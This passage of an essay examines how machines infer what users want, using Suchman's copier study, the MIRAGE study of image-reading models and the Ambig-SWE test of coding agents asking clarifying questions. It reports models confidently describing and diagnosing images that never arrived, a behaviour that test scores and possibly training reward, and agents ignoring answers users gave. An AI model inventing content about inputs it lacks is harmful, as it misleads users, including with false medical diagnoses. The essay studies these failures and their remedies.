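Finally, the user has to know the answer, and the woman printing programmes for the school concert did not. The people who most need to be asked a question may be worse than average at answering it, and an overall figure of 95% would not show this.

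Designers can reduce wrong guesses in three main ways. They can give the machine more evidence, make its limits plain to the user, or have it compensate for missing evidence, most obviously by asking the user.

### More evidence, and whether the machine uses it

New evidence helps only if it is more likely in one situation than in the other. A thousand readings that were equally likely in both would leave the copier's odds at 70 to 30, whereas detecting a single loose master in the feeder would have changed them a great deal.

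A machine can easily collect evidence that doesn't help it infer intent. In *The machine can say it but cannot hear it* (2026), people could tell apart messages that a machine had composed to express anger, fear, sadness or guilt, but their involuntary bodily responses showed no matching reaction that the machine could have monitored. A device that tracked such responses would collect plenty of data about its user, but the data would not show how she had taken the message.

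The machine also has to use the evidence it has. The cooking assistant that kept telling someone to add milk had a camera running while the milk went in. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found a more basic version of this problem in *MIRAGE*. They gave four leading models questions from six visual tests, with and without the pictures or video. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their scores without them.

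That percentage makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because part of the score a model keeps without the images comes from lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions about X-rays, random guessing would get about half right. The scores themselves are more informative. On 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with the images and about 44% without them. Random guessing among the five options would get about 20%, so the wording of the questions evidently helped a lot.

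Asadi and colleagues then discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. On the 240 microscopy questions that remained, the three models scored between 15% and 23% with the images, about as well as random guessing. The filter exaggerates the drop, since it keeps only questions on which all three models guessed wrong without the image. Still, a model that could read the images well would have answered many of them correctly. On a broader test of academic subjects, GPT-5.1 fell only from 76% to 67% after the same filtering, so it must have been using some of the images.

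Someone who sends a photograph to an assistant assumes that the reply depends on the photograph, but it may depend mostly on how they worded their question. If they ask what kind of rash this is, the assistant will probably name a rash, even if the photograph shows something else.

### Images that never arrived

The second remedy is to make the machine's limits plain. S1 assumed on her own that the copier could detect her document on the glass, but some language models have described images they never received.

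Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, and sent them without the images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They counted how often a model described an image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing, which they call a *mirage*. On average, the models did this more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added the kind of instructions people use to test models, most models did it 90–100% of the time. The descriptions included licence plates and expiry dates.

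The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without giving it any images. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told that she probably has skin cancer, and nothing in the reply would suggest that the assistant had no photograph.

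The test was hard because its questions presuppose an image, and the one about the fracture presupposes the injury too. The researchers also queried the models directly, without the standing instructions that a finished product adds, and did not measure how often uploads fail in ordinary use. All these models now have successors. But the questions closely resemble what a user would write if she believed her picture had uploaded.

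This failure should be unusually easy to prevent, because the software around the model can check whether a file arrived. If none did, the software could show both the model and the user a notice that there is no image. GPT-5.1 did behave differently when Asadi and colleagues told it that the images were missing and asked it to guess. Its scores fell on all three tests they tried. They think it became more cautious and stopped exploiting patterns in the questions.

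The model scored higher when it behaved as if it had an image. A developer who picks models by their scores on such tests would reward this behavior. Asadi and colleagues suspect that training also rewards it, because training rewards a correct answer to a question about a picture however the model reached it, but they have not shown this directly.

Asking the model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its written reasoning about an imaginary X-ray reads just like its reasoning about a real one. In her 1986 talk, Suchman borrowed a scene from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, in which a machine at a trade show gives a running commentary on its operations. Onlookers have to make sense of the machine by comparing the commentary with what they see it do. Users of a chat assistant get the commentary but cannot watch the operations.

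*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes the other half of the asymmetry, which is that a user has no direct access to an AI agent's intermediate plans, failed tools or conflicting memories. She has to infer them from logs, status signals and explanations, just as the agent infers her state from the traces she leaves. A log entry recording that an upload failed is better evidence than an explanation, because the entry comes from software that checked the upload, while the explanation comes from the same model whose answer is in doubt.

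A better check is to run the model twice, with and without the image, and compare the answers. If they hardly differ, the image probably had no effect. Asadi and colleagues report that a system built around such comparisons eliminated mirages from a set of models that read heart images, without making its diagnoses less accurate. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the comparison to label individual answers, then looks for signs of the same behaviour in a model's internal representations. Similar answers do not prove that the model ignored the image, since the question alone may suggest the same answer as the image. The check also requires an extra run.

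A specific notice is much more useful than a general one. A standing warning that the assistant can make mistakes applies to every conversation, so it gives the user no reason to doubt this one. If the assistant says "I didn't receive a photograph," she knows what is missing and what to do about it. But she still has to supply the missing evidence, and she can only do that if the assistant is right about what it lacks.

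### Asking before changing the code

Chat assistants seldom ask for missing information, so it is hard to learn from ordinary chats how much asking would help. Programming is a better test because checks can show whether the finished code works.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source software projects. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each report contained enough information to fix the problem. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a vaguer summary. AI coding agents then tried to fix the problems in three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full report and would answer questions. The third condition required the agents to ask questions because most of them didn't when they had a choice.

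Every model did better when it could ask questions than with the summary alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none did as well as with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report success rate, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The simulated user answered only from the report and said when something wasn't in it, so wrong answers can't explain much of the remaining gap. The agents must often have failed to ask for something important or failed to use what they learned.

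These results depended on forcing the agents to ask. The copier calculation assumed known odds of 70 to 30, but an agent that can't recognise a vague report can't estimate its odds. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested this by giving agents a mix of full reports and summaries and letting them decide whether to ask. A mild instruction allowed the agents to ask if anything was unclear, while a strong one described asking as critical to success.

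| Model | Mild instruction: asked about summaries | Mild instruction: asked about full reports | Strong instruction: asked about summaries | Strong instruction: asked about full reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
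| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions mainly when a report was missing information, at least with the strong instruction. Llama asked many questions when encouraged to, but it asked about complete reports just as often, so its questions were no sign that anything was missing. Surprisingly, DeepSeek-v2 asked less when the instruction was stronger. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it was about as good at programming as Claude Sonnet 4, so a model that is good at a task evidently won't always check what the task is.

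The models also differed in what they asked. The Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked roughly four questions, mainly about how the software was supposed to behave. DeepSeek-v2 asked straight away, often about details of the code that the person reporting the problem was unlikely to know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. By the earlier calculation, a question has no value if the agent could find the answer by looking, since it saves only that effort, or if the user would have to guess.

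*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects an agent's success, and trains models to ask questions based on those results rather than on general ideas about what makes a good question. This is the right thing to measure, because a question is useful only to the extent that its answer prevents mistakes.

An answer also has to change what the agent does. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 obtained almost the same amount of information from the simulated user, but Sonnet fixed about 40% of the problems and Haiku about 27%. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it sometimes requested the faulty file's location, received it, and then searched the code for the file anyway. It did slightly worse on the problems where it had this information than on the others.

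Asking questions led to more correct fixes but did not save work. Claude Sonnet 4 took an average of 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

Real users would probably benefit less than these figures suggest, since the simulated user was always available and never got annoyed. The summaries were also vaguer than most bad reports from real people, which tend to include at least an error message or some code. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well ask better questions. The comparison between the three conditions is still good evidence that missing information caused many of the failures, because the underlying problem was the same in each.

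Besides having the machine ask questions, a designer can make its wrong guesses less harmful. If a wrong instruction at the copier wastes 20 seconds instead of four minutes, a question is worth asking only if it takes less than five seconds. An assistant that shows a draft, or a program with an undo button, can often guess and let the user object. Coding agents can do something similar by testing a fix and discarding it if it fails. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only the summary and could not ask questions, it explored the code at length and tried several solutions. This used so much computing that the researchers ran that condition on only 100 of the 500 problems. Guessing works less well when a mistake is hard to undo, as when a cook adds too much salt, or when the user can't see what is wrong with a draft.

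### An intention that wasn't there yet

All of this assumes that the user's intent exists before anyone asks about it. The person at the copier either has a finished master or hasn't, and the machine has to find out which. Suchman thinks this leaves out something essential. In her 2021 afterword, she writes that making sense together involves more than recognising meanings that are already there. People also produce those meanings together as they go along, and none of them can specify in advance where this will lead.

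The pair copying the journal, for example, wanted a reduction only after they discovered how large its pages were. Even with a camera, a microphone and a complete record of their past copying, the program could not have detected this intention when they first filled in the form, because they did not have it yet.

But the program adapted when the pair went back and changed the form, so this example does not show that access is insufficient in general. A machine that keeps collecting evidence can respond to an intention once the user has formed it. The argument counts against inferring what somebody wants at the start and never revising that inference.

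Vera and Simon made a broader version of this reply in 1993. They argued that programs that work with symbols, meaning patterns that stand for something else, could already cope with complex and fast-changing surroundings, and that their opponents' alternative programs were themselves symbolic. In their view, acting sensibly in a situation means taking in information about it, updating an internal model and choosing what to do next. They held that a program that fails at this needs better information or a better model, because "situatedness" is not a separate ingredient that it could be missing.

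Suchman answered Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, and reused material from that issue in the first chapter of *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book. They disagreed partly about what a plan is. Vera and Simon meant a strategy that selects actions as information comes in, while Suchman meant something people make and consult, like a list or a diagram. In the original book's closing chapter, reprinted in the 2007 edition as *Conclusion to the 1st Edition* (2006), she objects that planning researchers list in advance the conditions under which each action is appropriate. She says these lists replace the continual judgement of what matters in the situation at hand.

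This is exactly right about the copier's program, whose designer had written down every condition and its matching instruction. It is much less true of a coding agent. Nobody listed the conditions under which Claude Sonnet 4 should reproduce an error, read a particular file or abandon one fix for another, and it did these things in response to what it found. In 2021 Suchman called fitting plans to circumstances a "profound, and unsolved, problem" for machines, but that is now too strong, at least for programming.

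The success of language models only partly supports Vera and Simon. They were right that a computer could adapt to circumstances through computation alone. But people had designed the symbols and rules in most of the programs they cited, whereas a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Whether its success supports symbolic models depends on how broadly one defines "symbol", and Vera and Simon defined it very broadly.

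Learned behaviour can be rigid too. When Qwen 3 Coder searched for a file after the user had told it where the file was, Vijayvargiya and colleagues thought it was following a set routine for problems of this kind. Claude Haiku 3.5 used a fixed template of three questions, whatever the report contained. No designer wrote these routines as steps in a procedure, but the user's answer affected them about as little as "We did that" affected the copier.

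### What counts as context

Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who drew on the same sociological tradition as Suchman, argued in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004) that sensing more of the user's surroundings would not solve this problem. He was writing about devices that adjust to things like their user's location. Their designers, he said, treated context as information that they could specify in advance, that stayed much the same from one occasion to the next, and that was separate from what the user was doing. Dourish thought that what people do determines what counts as context. An object or a fact becomes relevant to people because of the particular activity they are engaged in, and it may stop being relevant a minute later.

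The blind chef kept track of his ingredients by the shape and texture of his bowls, which he had arranged so that he could identify the salt by the texture of its bowl. In most kitchens that texture is irrelevant, and no sensible designer would list it among the facts to record. A camera could have recorded the bowls perfectly without giving an assistant any idea of what they meant to him.

Dourish's argument is very damaging to a system like the copier's, which could record only the kinds of fact its designer had provided for. It is less damaging to a chat assistant, because a language model's designers don't need to decide beforehand which kinds of fact will matter. The chef could tell the assistant that the ridged bowl holds the salt, and it could use that in its next reply even though nobody had designed a field for bowls.

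Some person or system still has to choose which facts reach the assistant. The chef would have to realise that the assistant had no information about his bowls and think them worth explaining. A memory feature has to select what to bring back from earlier conversations, and a camera system has to discard most of what it records. These choices come before it is clear which facts will be relevant. A weaker form of Dourish's objection therefore still holds. It explains why a large store of personal data may not contain the one fact that matters, or may contain it with nothing to mark it as important.

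### Settling what "shorter" means

Suchman's claim that people produce meaning jointly is harder to test, because most tests rule it out from the start. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user has a complete report and answers from it. If an agent asks whether a function should return an empty list or raise an error, and the report doesn't cover this, the user replies that it doesn't have that information. A real person who had never considered the matter might think for a moment and decide. The question would then have helped create the intention it asked about. Excluding this is reasonable, since the checks on the finished code require a fixed right answer, but it means the test measures only how well agents recover an intention that already exists.

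Suppose a woman asks a chat assistant for a shorter version of a letter, and it cuts the letter by half. She replies that this is too short and has lost the part about her mother. The next version restores that part and leaves out the part about the weather, and she is happy with it. She probably had no exact length in mind at first, and may not have known that the part about her mother mattered until she saw the letter without it. She and the assistant worked out what "shorter" meant for this letter through the exchange. The assistant could not have inferred it from either her first message or any record of her past alone.

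In practice, this exchange looks a lot like joint production. Suchman wrote in 2021 that there had been "notably little progress" towards systems capable of social interaction. An exchange like this one is progress, even though the user guides most of it. The user has to notice what is wrong with each version, and the assistant seldom says unprompted that it was unsure.

The mirages are better evidence for Suchman's side. Her 1985 report stresses that people communicate within a world that both of them can refer to and take for granted. When a user asks about a photograph that failed to upload and the assistant describes it, they seem to be discussing the same object, but there is no photograph in the conversation. Two people would notice this almost at once, because the one who hadn't received the photograph would say so. The user and the assistant can continue for some time, with each new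 message fitting the last, as S1 and the copier did after she had loaded a single page.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that humans and language models would remain unequal in conversation however much the models improved. On this account, taking part in a conversation involves making commitments that other people can hold you to. A language model produces sentences, but only humans judge whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio attributes this difference to standing rather than ability, so no behaviour by a model could show that it had become an equal participant, although future institutions might conceivably give an artificial system that standing.

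No behaviour could refute Fenoglio's claim, so it can't predict any behaviour either. Even if Fenoglio is right, an assistant won't necessarily misread a request for a shorter letter or forget to ask about a missing file. An assistant with no standing could still infer people's intentions extremely well, so the argument doesn't settle whether better access would be enough to work out what somebody wants.

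The copier study draws attention to who bears the consequences of mistakes. The calculation that weighed asking a question against guessing wrong assumed that one person would bear the consequences of both and also decide when to ask. At the copier, the user lost the four minutes, but the designer had decided what the program would ask. A company that runs a chat assistant can easily find out that users dislike being asked questions, because some of them leave without answering. It is much less likely to learn that a confident wrong guess wasted someone's afternoon, especially if she ended the chat with "never mind, thanks".
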